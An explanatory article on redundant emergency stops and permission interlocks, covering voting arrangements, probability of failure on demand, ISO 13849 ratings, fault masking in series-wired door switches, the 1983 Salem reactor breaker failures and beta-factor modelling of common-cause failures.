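# Redundancy and Independent Verification of Emergency Stops and Permission Controls for Autonomous Systems

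## What stop and permission functions do and how they fail

An emergency stop halts a machine, plant or program that has become dangerous. A permission control keeps a dangerous action from starting until set conditions hold, such as a closed door, a turned key or a second person's approval. Factories, refineries, reactors, weapons and rockets depend on both, as do companies that let AI models act through tools and accounts. These controls are rarely needed, so one can be broken for months before anybody finds out. Engineers guard against this with backup components, regular tests and designs in which no single component or person can disable the whole system.

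### A robot behind a fence

Many industrial robot arms work inside a fenced cell. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors, describes the usual safeguards. Fences, interlocked guards, light curtains and scanners keep people away from the moving arm, and in most circumstances the robot goes to a safe state when a worker enters. A simple cell might have one door with a red button next to it. Pressing the button or opening the door stops the arm, and the arm cannot start while the door is open.

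The button triggers a *stop function*, which must bring a system to a safe state on demand. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing the harm in question. For the arm, that means standing still, though some parts may still need power. *Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's international standard for emergency stops, notes that brakes or a magnetic chuck (a magnetic clamp) may have to keep working, since the chuck could otherwise release the workpiece. The standard also requires that a single human action be enough to start the stop. The stop must be available at all times, override the machine's other operations, and stay in force until a person deliberately resets it. The design should also let people press the button without having to weigh the consequences first.

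The door carries a *permission function*, which must block a dangerous action until stated conditions are met. For weapons and rockets, this is usually called arming. The switch on the door is an *interlock*, a device or program that prevents an action while a condition is unmet. Under ISO (2024), the companion standard on guards, hazardous motion cannot begin until an interlocked guard is closed, and opening the guard during motion must produce a stop command, so one door switch serves as both a permission and a stop function. If the machine takes time to stop, a lock can also hold the door shut until the hazard has passed.

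A cell with a stop button still needs an interlock. ISO states that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up and may not substitute for guards. The button blocks start commands only after someone presses it, and a maintenance worker who has just stepped into the cell may see no emergency and so no reason to press it. The door switch does not depend on the worker's judgement. Resetting the button or closing the door must not restart the arm; motion requires a separate start command.

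Sometimes a worker has to be inside the guarded area while the robot is powered, for instance to teach it a new path. For that case, OSHA describes another permission function, a hand-held enabling switch with three positions. The arm moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, and no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

### Failing to stop and stopping for nothing

A *dangerous failure* occurs when the arm keeps moving after a worker presses the button, or when the interlock lets the arm start with the door open. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, defines a *spurious trip* as the activation of a safety function when there is no demand. Examples are the arm halting with nobody near the button and the interlock refusing to let it start with the door shut.

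The kind of failure a fault causes depends on the wiring. Designers commonly wire a machine to run only while current flows, so any interruption stops it. A broken wire then causes a shutdown even when nothing is wrong with the process, so Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) classes an open circuit as a "safe or spurious" failure. But if a contact welds shut, current keeps flowing after a worker presses the stop button, and the machine keeps running.

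"Safe failures" can still create risks. Ye points out that operators who see too many false trips stop trusting the function and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. After each false trip, people also have to investigate and restart the plant, which gives them more chances to make mistakes and costs production. IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate. Ye reports that safety engineers often ignore this requirement and that the standards provide no formula for calculating the rate.

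People notice a spurious trip, but a failed stop button looks like a working one until somebody presses it. The usual measure of this kind of failure is the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that a protective function does not work when someone needs it. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that this chance rises with time until somebody finds and repairs the fault.

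Hence the *proof test*, a periodic test that should reveal faults which would otherwise stay hidden until a real demand. AIChE's *proof test*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the aim as a repair that leaves the system "as good as new", or as near to it as practical. The effect of testing is easy to calculate. Suppose hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate λ, and a technician tests the circuit at intervals of length T. Just after a test the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero. Just before the next test it has climbed to about λT. The average over the interval is half of that:

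PFD ≈ λT / 2

*Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), published by the 61508 Association, an industry group concerned with the general safety-system standard IEC 61508, uses this formula for faults that only a test can reveal. If a circuit fails dangerously once in fifty years on average (λ = 0.02 per year) and is tested once a year, its average PFD is 1%. Testing it twice a year lowers that to 0.5%.

That calculation assumes that the test finds every fault. HSE gives an example of a partial test that misses some, on a valve with a dangerous failure rate of 0.016 per year in a plant that shuts down only once every four years. With a full test at each shutdown, the valve's average PFD is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which moves the valve only part of the way, lowers the average PFD to 0.015. Of that, 0.014 comes from faults that the partial test misses and that remain undetected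 until the next shutdown. Some parts, such as the explosion suppression canister HSE cites, cannot be tested without destroying them.

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits functions that seldom have to act. The door of a robot cell may open many times in a shift, so machinery engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023) sets out.

### Adding channels

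A *channel* is one complete path from sensing a demand to acting on it: the button, its wiring, a relay and the heavy switch that feeds the motor. With only one channel, one welded contact can leave the arm running. This is a *single-point failure*, one fault that defeats the whole function by itself. The natural remedy is a second channel, but two channels can disagree, so the designer must decide in advance which one prevails.

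If the designer wires two contacts in series, one after the other on the same line, either can cut the current. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook on these calculations, describes the result: both channels have to fail dangerously before the stop fails, and false trips become more frequent. If the contacts sit side by side, in parallel, current flows until both open, so the two channels must agree to stop. With three channels, a majority can decide. The shorthand for these arrangements is MooN, "M out of N", where M is the number of channels that must call for a stop. (Writers sometimes count failures instead. The 61508 Association calls the same pair "1oo2 to survive" and "2oo2 to fail".)

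Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing dangerously when a demand comes and a 2% chance of tripping spuriously in a year. Every figure in the table also depends on the channels being independent, so that a fault in one does not make a fault in another more likely.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing dangerously | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel (1oo1) | 1% | 2% |
| Two channels, either can stop (1oo2) | 0.01% | 3.96% |
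| Two channels, both must agree to stop (2oo2) | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Three channels, two must agree to stop (2oo3) | about 0.03% | about 0.12% |

Suppose each of two channels independently has a 1% chance of being dead and a 2% chance of sending a false signal. If either channel can stop the machine, the stop fails only when both are dead (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%), but a single false signal causes a spurious trip (1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%). If both channels must agree, a spurious trip requires two false signals (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%), but one dead channel defeats the stop (1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%). Requiring agreement therefore reduces spurious trips but makes the stop almost twice as likely to fail as it would be with one channel, because the machine has two single points of failure instead of one.

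Majority voting produces fewer dangerous failures and fewer spurious trips than a single channel, because two channels must fail to cause either. Any of three pairs could fail, so the probabilities are roughly 3 × 0.01² for dangerous failures and 3 × 0.02² for spurious trips. GlobalSpec describes what happens after one channel fails. If that channel is stuck calling for a stop, either of the other two can complete the majority. If it can no longer call for a stop, the other two must agree. The machine keeps running in both cases, but in the second case it is less protected than it would be by a single healthy channel until someone repairs the fault.

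Ye gives the rule for any number of channels. If M out of N channels must signal a stop, then M false signals cause a spurious trip, and avoiding the trip requires at least N − M + 1 channels that give no false signal. For two out of five, that is four channels. The stop fails once N − M + 1 channels cannot signal a stop. For small probabilities, the 61508 Association approximates the chance of this failure as the number of ways to choose N − M + 1 channels from N, multiplied by the single-channel PFD raised to the power N − M + 1. Ye found an incorrect spurious trip formula for two out of four in a technical report from ISA, the automation engineers' society.

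Published tables differ slightly from the one above. PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine, uses the same 1% channel and gets 0.013% for two channels when either can trigger a stop, and 0.04% for two out of three. The difference comes from the timing of tests. A PFD is an average over the interval between tests, and if technicians test both channels on the same day, both are least reliable at the same time, late in the interval. Multiplying the two averages gives λ²T²/4. Averaging the product, which is correct for channels tested together, gives λ²T²/3, a third more. PTQ warns against using such simplified formulas in real designs.

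The table overstates the risk of spurious stops, at least for a plant with attentive technicians. Its 0.04% for two channels that must agree assumes that a false signal on one channel persists until the other gives one too, even months later. If technicians clear each false signal within 100 hours, Ye's formula gives about 0.001% a year for independent channels.

The effect of redundant channels on dangerous failures and false trips depends on how the channels are combined. In GlobalSpec's results for a detailed model of industrial controllers, letting either of two channels stop the process cut the probability of dangerous failure by a factor of about 48 but doubled the probability of a false trip. Requiring both channels to agree had nearly the opposite effect, and two-out-of-three voting cut both probabilities by a factor of about 15. In a thesis on designing such systems, Torres Echeverria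 treats probability of failure on demand, spurious trip rate and lifetime cost as three separate objectives.

Designers also have to consider where to add redundant parts. One of Ye's examples is a system that acts when pressure reaches 48 bar. It has three pressure sensors, of which two must agree, one logic unit, and two shut-off valves, either of which can block the flow. If each part has the table's 1% chance of failing on demand, the whole system fails on demand about 1.04% of the time, slightly worse than one part alone. Almost all of that risk comes from the logic unit, which has no backup. If each part has the table's 2% chance of a false signal, the system trips needlessly about 6% of the time, mostly because either valve can close by itself.

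### Why two keys resemble two stop channels

A lock that opens only when two people turn their keys, an arrangement familiar from the arming of weapons, follows the same logic as two channels of which either can stop the system. Either key holder can prevent the action by not turning the key, just as either of two contacts in series can cut the current. Channels in parallel also require agreement, but to stop the system rather than to let it act.

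Using the table's figures, suppose a lock needs two keys, and each key has a 1% chance of turning when it should not, through a fault, a mistake or a deception, and a 2% chance of failing to turn when it should. A wrongful release requires both keys to turn wrongly, which has a 0.01% chance. A proper order is blocked if either key fails to turn, which has a 3.96% chance. If either key could open the lock alone, so that work could continue with one holder away, the chance of wrongful release would rise to 1.99% and the chance of needless refusal would fall to 0.04%. An office makes the same trade-off when it names a deputy who can approve payments alone.

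A robot cell can require two permissions through two switches on the same door, wired in series. The arm starts only if both switches register the door as shut, so it stays idle if either switch sticks open.

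## How an emergency stop circuit finds its own faults

If one of the two contacts in an emergency stop circuit has welded shut and nobody knows, only one channel can still stop the machine. Machine builders therefore wire these circuits so that most faults either stop the machine at once or block the next restart.

### One press of the button

In a common circuit, two lines run from a safety relay, a small unit that supervises the stop function, to the button and back. Each line passes through its own contact in the button, and current flows through both lines while the machine runs. The relay also powers two contactors, heavy switches wired in series in the motor's power supply so that either one alone can cut the power. Pressing the button opens both contacts, which causes the relay to cut its output, and springs then pull the contactors open.

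A surge of current can melt the surface of a small contact and weld it shut. Emergency stop buttons use positive opening, in which a rigid part carries the force of the hand directly to the contact and breaks the weld. A spring alone might not break even a light weld. If one of the two contacts stays closed anyway, the other still opens its line and the machine stops. The relay detects that only one line has lost current and blocks a restart until both lines have opened and closed again.

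The two contacts still share one button head. If it jams or its plunger snaps, both contacts stay closed, and comparing the lines misses the fault because both appear normal. In a worked calculation, IDEC's *Order of actions and safety principles* handles such mechanical faults by "fault exclusion", which means assuming, with reasons given, that a fault will not occur. It also limits how many times the button may operate. A regular test press checks the assumption.

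A broken wire cuts the current and stops the machine, but a short circuit between the two lines is harder to detect. If both lines carry the same voltage, pressing the button still cuts power to both, so the short stays hidden. If one contact later fails to open, its line feeds the other through the short and the machine keeps running. Designers commonly detect such shorts in one of two ways. They can run the lines at opposite polarity, so that a short between them overloads the supply. A drive manual, *Safety Function STO*, shows a circuit in which wiring shorts blow a fuse this way. Or the relay can send brief test pulses down each line at different times and detect a short when a pulse appears on the wrong line. Where neither method is practical, protecting the wires may be enough. Beckhoff's *Application example for STO function (Cat. 3, PL d)* keeps the wiring between its safety output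 and the motor drive inside one cabinet, so designers can assume no such short will occur.

The safety relay's own contacts, usually in two internal relays, can also weld shut. A rigid linkage joins the contacts within each internal relay, so if a working contact welds shut, the contact that normally closes at rest stays open. The other internal relay still cuts the output, but the safety relay cannot switch on again because its restart circuit runs through the rest contacts of both internal relays.

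Contactors use the same principle. Each of the two contactors has an auxiliary contact that closes only when its main contacts have opened, and a feedback loop runs through both auxiliary contacts to the safety relay. If one contactor welds, the other still stops the motor, but the loop stays open, so pressing reset has no effect. Eaton monitors contactors this way in an emergency stop circuit built around its safety relay.

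The reset button can also fail. It may jam, or a worker may tape it down to save time. If the relay accepted a steady signal, it would then reset itself as soon as someone released the stop button. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary from the German accident insurers' research institute, explains that the current standard requires a monitored change in the signal. A reset button stuck in one position produces no change, so the machine stays stopped.

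Many of these checks work only when the circuit switches, so each press of the button also tests the circuit. If a contactor welds as it closes on Monday and nobody stops the machine until Friday, the machine runs all week with only one contactor able to stop it. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from Germany's electrical manufacturers, notes that the standard's two-channel designs do not have to detect a fault until the next demand. If no demand comes, the fault can remain indefinitely.

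### Cutting the power

The machine runs only while current flows, so a power cut stops it just as a broken wire does. A circuit that needed current to stop the machine would fail in a power cut, and a broken wire could go unnoticed until an emergency. The manual reset also keeps the machine from starting by itself when power returns.

ZVEI calls this the de-energisation principle and warns designers not to use it where losing power would itself cause danger. DGUV reports that designers must now specify what a machine does when it loses energy, which may require, for example, mechanical brakes or non-return valves on cylinders. Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, need a different approach.

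Even where cutting power is safe, it may not be the quickest way to stop. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* sets out the stop categories of IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled.
- **Category 1** keeps power on to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it.
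- **Category 2** is a controlled stop that leaves the power on afterwards.

On an electronic drive, a category 0 stop removes the motor's torque. According to Schneider Electric's *Application Examples STO*, a moving motor then slows under friction, gravity and any other forces acting on it, presumably until it coasts to a standstill. A heavy saw blade could keep turning for a long time. A category 1 stop can stop it sooner by using the motor as a brake, but braking depends on a working drive. To address this, a timer can remove the torque after a set delay, whether or not the blade has stopped. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches a function of this type, SS1-t, to category 1.

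The emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, applies to machines using any kind of energy. It requires the stop to end dangerous movement without creating new hazards, which can mean slowing the machine at a particular rate or shutting parts down in a set order. The designer may choose category 0 or 1. *Stop Categories* explains that category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the power on, which would still endanger people near the machine.

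### Rating the design

ISO 13850 describes what an emergency stop must do. ISO 13849-1 defines how to rate how dependably the control system does it, using performance levels from a (lowest) to e. The designer first determines the required level from how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. Level d corresponds to an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours, or roughly every 114 to 1,140 years for a machine that runs continuously.

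The level a design achieves depends on four inputs, one of which is its architecture. The standard sorts architectures into "categories", which are unrelated to the stop categories. In categories B and 1, a single fault can defeat the function, though category 1 uses well-tried components to make that less likely. Category 2 adds automatic tests of the channel. According to DGUV, these tests must either run at least 100 times as often as demands arise, or run at the moment of demand and still prevent the hazard. Category 3 has redundant channels, so one fault does not defeat the function, but undetected faults can build up until the function fails. Category 4 requires enough diagnostics to prevent such a build-up from defeating the function.

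The *mean time to dangerous failure* measures the reliability of each channel. For parts that fail at a constant rate, it is one divided by that rate. For parts that wear out, designers start from the number of operations by which 10% have failed dangerously. IDEC uses 100,000 for each button contact. The standard's formula divides this by a tenth of the operations per year, so a button pressed daily gets 100,000 / (0.1 × 365), or about 2,740 years. Outside category 4, the standard caps each channel's value at 100 years so that designers cannot rely on good components to make up for a weak architecture.

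*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the dangerous failure rate that a system's own checks detect:

coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Finally, categories 2 to 4 need a passing score on a checklist of precautions against *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several channels. The checklist awards points for measures such as separating the channels and using different designs. It does not measure how often channels fail together. The designer then uses a chart to convert the inputs into a performance level.

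### An emergency stop on one chip

*An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a prototype that the students built for autonomous vehicles with support from Volvo Group. The prototype replaces the safety relay with two processors of different types on a single chip. Channel A uses a processor built into the chip, and channel B uses one that the students configured in the chip's programmable logic.

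The two channels read the button through separate input pins, and each runs its own stop program. Every 5 milliseconds they exchange messages containing their status, a sequence number and a checksum. If the messages stop, or the channels disagree for 30 milliseconds, the receiving channel enters an error state that lasts until someone resets it. Each channel also compares two copies of its critical data every millisecond, checks that its program has not changed, and tests its processor. A watchdog timer restarts a processor that hangs.

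The thesis arrives at these ratings:

| Input | Scale in the standard | Chalmers prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Category 3 |
| Mean time to dangerous failure, per channel | Low: 3–10 years; medium: 10–30; high: 30–100 | Channel A 116,962 years, channel B 1,863 years; both count as 100 |
| Diagnostic coverage | None: under 60%; low: 60–90%; medium: 90–99%; high: 99% or more | Channel A 96%, channel B 93% |
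| Common-cause score | At least 65 out of 100 | 80 |
| **Performance level** | a to e | d |

The coverage figures are averages of estimates for input, logic and output. Wen and Tan estimate that comparing the channels detects 99% of dangerous input and output failures, a value they take from the standard. For logic, they average the coverage of two memory checks and a processor test. Channel A gets 90% for all three. Channel B gets 90% for each memory check but 60% for its less thorough processor test, so its logic average is 80%.

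Channel A: (99 + 90 + 99) / 3 = 96%

Channel B: (99 + 80 + 99) / 3 ≈ 93%

A plain average is correct only if input, logic and output contribute equally to dangerous failures. If logic accounts for more than about 47% of the dangerous failures in channel B, the channel's coverage falls below 90%, into the low range. That alone would not change the rating, since the standard's chart still gives level d to a category 3 design with low coverage and highly reliable channels.

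The two 99% estimates are more doubtful. DGUV reports that, under the 2023 edition, comparing signals without active test pulses qualifies for 99% only if the application exercises the signals at least once a month. If it exercises them less than once a year, the estimate is 0%. The prototype has no test pulses on its inputs, and an emergency stop may go unused for months. If the input and output estimates were both 0%, channel B's average would be 27%, which is too low for category 3. Pressing the button once a month as a test could largely resolve this problem for the button, but the outputs have a further problem.

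The prototype's outputs only light indicator lamps. No circuit combines the two channels' decisions to cut power to a vehicle. Nothing reads the outputs back the way the feedback loop does for contactors, so a failed output driver would go undetected. The reliability figures cover only the chip, not the button or whatever would stop the vehicle.

The common-cause score has a similar weakness. Of the 80 points, 25 are for protection against electromagnetic interference. Wen and Tan expect a finished vehicle to have this protection but did not test it. Without those points the score is 55, below the pass mark. Interference matters because both channels share one chip. Wen and Tan acknowledge that comparing the channels cannot reveal a disturbance that affects both in the same way, such as a fault in a shared power supply.

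The students tested fault detection by disconnecting inputs and by injecting faults with software commands. Each channel detected the other's faults and entered the error state in every case. Most of the commands set a fault flag directly, so those tests show that the system reacts to a reported fault, but not that its checks would find a damaged processor or corrupted memory.

Wen and Tan call level d a conservative claim because the chart could allow level e for these inputs, but the claim is conservative only if the inputs are correct. The prototype shows that two different processors on one chip can monitor each other, but a complete stop function would still have to meet the requirements for level d.

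### When a healthy door hides a fault

Comparing two lines works well when they serve one button or door. But to save cable and inputs, builders often wire several buttons or door switches in series, so that opening any of them interrupts both lines. ISO's technical report on series-connected door switches describes a weakness called *fault masking*, in which operating the working devices resets a fault or prevents it from being detected.

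Suppose three doors share a pair of lines and one of the contacts on door 1 has stuck closed. When a worker opens door 1, only one line loses current, so the machine stops and the relay blocks a restart. To find the problem, the worker opens and closes door 2. Both lines lose and regain current together, which clears the fault and lets the worker restart the machine. Door 1 still has only one working contact. If the switch lever for that contact later breaks, opening the door will not stop the machine.

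The relay may never detect the first fault. If door 2 is already open when the worker opens door 1, both lines are dead, so there is no difference between them for the relay to detect.

ISO limits the diagnostic coverage that designers may claim for such a chain. Its simplified method depends on how many doors there are and how often people use them:

| Doors opened more than once an hour | Other doors | Highest coverage allowed |
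|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | Medium |
| 0 | 5 to 30 | Low |
| 0 | More than 30 | None |
| 1 | 1 | Medium |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | Low |
| 1 | 5 or more | None |
| 2 or more | Any number | None |

If more than one operator can open separate doors, the designer must count one extra frequently used door. In one of ISO's examples, an operator opens one door ten times a day to load material, and four others are opened about ten times a year, so the designer can claim low diagnostic coverage. In a similar example with several operators, the simplified method gives no coverage and limits the design to performance level c. No chain of this kind can exceed level d, and the designer can never claim any coverage if people can be expected to have two doors open at once.

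Better wiring recovers some of the lost coverage. Under ISO's more detailed method, both examples reach medium coverage if the relay uses test pulses, because the cable runs out through the doors and returns separately. Designers can avoid masking entirely by giving each door its own input or by using switches that test themselves.

Emergency stop buttons in series can mask faults in the same way, though people seldom press two at once. Mixing different devices in series is worse, and ISO recommends assuming no diagnostic coverage when a chain of door switches also contains contacts with another purpose, even those of an ordinary limit switch with no safety role.

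### Running on one channel

A two-channel machine that detects a fault in one channel usually stops until someone repairs the fault. ZVEI argues that this can be unnecessarily costly in connected factories, where one fault may halt production elsewhere. It proposes letting some machines keep running for a limited time, since the remaining channel can still stop them.

The risk depends heavily on how long the machine runs on its remaining channel. If that channel has a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years, its chance of failing is about 0.06% within a week and 3.3% within a year. ZVEI allows up to a week, or less if the machine builder's risk assessment requires it. The control system must warn operators and stop the machine when the time runs out or a second fault appears. Nobody may start another period without a repair.

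This reasoning holds only for a random fault confined to one channel. If heat, damp or a programming error disabled the first channel, the second may soon fail too. ZVEI therefore requires an immediate stop for faults with a systematic or common cause. The part of the control system that distinguishes these from random faults must be at least as dependable as the stop function. This is difficult to achieve because a welded contact has the same effect on the relay whether the cause was age or a surge that also damaged the neighbouring contact.

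ZVEI also describes ways to keep the machine running for longer. The machine could move only at creep speed, for example, or the operator could add barriers and use specially trained staff. The manufacturer must design these arrangements in advance. When ZVEI published its proposal in 2019, no standard described this kind of operation.

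## Redundant channels that fail from a shared cause

On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey when the water level in its steam generators fell sharply. The protection system signalled a shutdown, but neither of the two breakers that should have cut power to the control rods opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Investigators focused on the reason for the manual shutdown and did not notice that the breakers had failed. On 25 February, during another startup, both breakers failed again, and operators shut the reactor down by hand after 25 seconds.

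### Two breakers with the same worn part

*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission risk analysis of both events, reports that the breakers sat in series on the power supply that held up the control rods. Opening either breaker would drop the rods into the core, so Salem had two channels that could each stop the reactor. The design also followed the de-energisation principle, since a power cut would drop the rods too.

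Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment acted when its coil lost power, and the shunt coil acted when it received power. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachments. In both events, the attachments' latches jammed in both breakers, so the breakers stayed closed when the power was removed. The manual trip operated both devices, and the shunt coils opened the breakers.

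The device that failed was the one designed to act on loss of power. When power is lost, a latch has to move, and dirt or wear can stop it. NRC's *Issue 75*, which summarises the case and its consequences, attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

Westinghouse, which supplied the breakers, had warned of the problem nine years earlier. In December 1973 a breaker at the H. B. Robinson plant failed a routine test because of friction in the same linkage. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) reprints Westinghouse's follow-up letter, which recommended cleaning, inspection and light lubrication, at first every six months. The bulletin also lists similar failures at Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island and St. Lucie, and two recent ones at Salem itself. In each case only one of the two breakers jammed, so the other could still shut down the reactor. Each failure could therefore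 look like an isolated fault, which the second breaker was there to cover.

When NRC issued the bulletin on the day of the second Salem event, it could not tell whether the breakers had worked on 22 February, because the manual trip had come at almost the same time as the automatic signal. It told plants with these breakers to test the undervoltage attachment separately from the shunt coil, in most cases within 24 hours. A test that operates both devices together can open the breaker even if one has jammed. NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* covers 50 facilities and reports malfunctions of the attachment at only two sites besides Salem. This suggests that Salem's own maintenance was the problem, though the bulletin also went to plants that did not use this breaker.

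In July 1983 NRC imposed wider requirements on plant owners:

- At reactors built by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox, the automatic signal had to operate the shunt coil as well.
- Owners had to test the trip system while the plant was running, including separate tests of its different trip devices.
- They had to describe their maintenance programmes for the breakers and test equipment after working on it, before returning it to service.
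- After an unplanned shutdown, they had to analyse what had happened and decide whether a restart was safe. They also needed records good enough to show whether the safety equipment had worked.

The last requirement addressed the reason for the second event, which was that the plant had restarted without anybody noticing the first failure.

An NRC task force blamed poor maintenance and poor management, yet its principal remedy was an additional shutdown system of a different design. According to the NRC's minutes of a 1983 meeting, one participant, W. Kerr, objected and asked how that remedy matched the problem. It addresses part of the problem, because a different mechanism is less likely to jam for the same reason at the same time, but the same people would still maintain it.

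*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes root causes from coupling factors. A *root cause* is the basic reason a component fails, such as a dry linkage. A *coupling factor* is whatever exposes several components to the same cause, such as an identical design or a shared maintenance routine. Of these remedies, better lubrication removes a root cause, while a shutdown system of a different design weakens the coupling.

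### The beta factor

The risk analysis of Salem illustrates how much coupling can matter. In its model, the first breaker normally has a 0.15% chance of failing when needed. If the breakers were independent, both would fail about twice in a million demands. But NRC gives the second breaker a 19% chance of failing once the first has failed, which raises the rate of double failures to about 285 in a million.

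NRC estimated a 0.23% chance of core damage in each of the two actual events, given that both breakers had already failed. The estimate assumes a 10% chance that operators would not trip the reactor by hand. It may overstate the danger, since the reactor was at no more than 20% power and the model did not account for the milder conditions.

Most reliability calculations express coupling through the *beta factor* (β), the fraction of a channel's dangerous undetected failures that affect all the channels together. If each channel has such failures at rate λ, shared causes account for βλ and individual faults for (1 − β)λ.

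If technicians test both channels together, at intervals of length T, two independent faults coincide with an average probability of (λT)²/3. Only the individual faults count here, so λ becomes (1 − β)λ:

(1 − β)²(λT)² / 3

A shared fault needs to occur only once to disable both channels, so it adds βλT/2, just as it would in a single channel. For a pair of which either channel can stop the machine, the total is:

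PFD ≈ (1 − β)²(λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

For a single channel the distinction makes no difference, and the formula remains λT/2.

Take a valve that fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, with a test once a year (T = 8,760 hours) and a β of 12%. One valve has a PFD of about 4.4 × 10⁻³, or one failure in 228 demands. Two independent valves would fail together with a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, an improvement of about 170 times. With the shared cause included:

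0.88² × (0.00876)² / 3 + 0.12 × 0.00876 / 2 ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00053 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁴

The second valve now makes the function only 8 times as dependable. About 96% of the remaining risk comes from the shared term, so Lundteigen drops the other term as an approximation in *Erfaring med fellesfeil etter driftsgjennomganger*, a Norwegian slide presentation on field experience with shared failures.

Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives almost the same result using only the PFD of one channel: 4/3 × PFD² + β × PFD. Adding a second identical channel can therefore reduce the PFD by a factor of at most 1/β. With a β of 12%, that limit is about 8.3, however reliable the individual valves are.

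### Adding a third identical channel

Two channels give an 8-fold gain, but in the simple beta-factor model a third valve lowers the total PFD by less than 4%. A shared cause disables all three valves, so the term βλT/2 does not change. If the valves failed independently, three valves of which any one can stop the flow would have a PFD of (λT)³/4, about 150 times lower than that of two.

This is too pessimistic, because some causes affect two channels but not the third. The PDS method, which the Norwegian research institute SINTEF maintains for the petroleum industry, multiplies the shared term by a factor that depends on the arrangement (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*). The factor is 1 when either of two channels can act, 0.5 when any one of three can act, and 2 when two of three must agree.

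The table applies both versions of the model to the same valve. For the voting arrangement, the independent part of the PFD is (λT)² rather than (λT)²/3, because three pairs can fail.

| Arrangement | Independent | β = 12%, simple model | β = 12%, PDS factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Two, either can stop | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three, any can stop | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
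| Three, two must agree | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

Even with the more favorable factor, adding a third channel only halves the risk. Testing the original two channels twice a year instead of once would reduce the risk by about as much, because the shared-cause term is proportional to the time between tests.

The factor of 2 for majority voting follows from the factor of 0.5 for three channels. The 0.5 means that half of the shared failures that disable any particular pair also disable the third channel, while the other half leave it working. Three channels form three pairs, so failures of exactly two channels contribute 3 × 0.5 and failures of all three contribute another 0.5, for a total of 2. Any of these failures defeats a vote that needs two working channels. By this calculation, two-out-of-three voting is only about four times as dependable as a single valve, although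 it still protects against false signals from one channel.

Shared causes also account for most of the PFD at lower values of β. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives a worked example of three pressure sensors in a two-out-of-three voting arrangement, each with half the failure rate of the valve above and a β of 10%. Their PFD is 2.36 × 10⁻⁴. The shared-cause term, calculated without an extra factor for the voting arrangement, makes up about 93% of it.

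### Counting shared failures in maintenance records

The results of these calculations depend heavily on β. For a long time, petroleum engineers had little data from which to estimate it, so they relied mainly on figures from the nuclear industry and expert judgement. The nuclear industry had worked on common-cause failures since the 1970s, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guidance on modelling them to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

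Designers could also use a checklist in IEC 61508, with about 40 questions on matters such as separation, training and environmental testing. The score determines β, which ranges from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues find the checklist insensitive, because a designer usually has to improve several answers before β changes. They also suspect that the upper limit on β is too low for some plants.

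To get better figures, the SINTEF team reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, the reports that staff file when equipment needs attention. These covered three to four years at six offshore and onshore Norwegian oil and gas facilities. The researchers spent three to five days at each facility working with its specialists to separate dangerous failures from harmless ones and identify those that no automatic check had detected.

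The group counted failures as shared when components of the same type failed from the same root cause and the failures were found in the same test or at about the same time. When the records showed no clear cause, the group sometimes inferred one from similar components failing in the same way.

| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in shared events | β in SINTEF's 2013 handbook | β proposed in 2015 |
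|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

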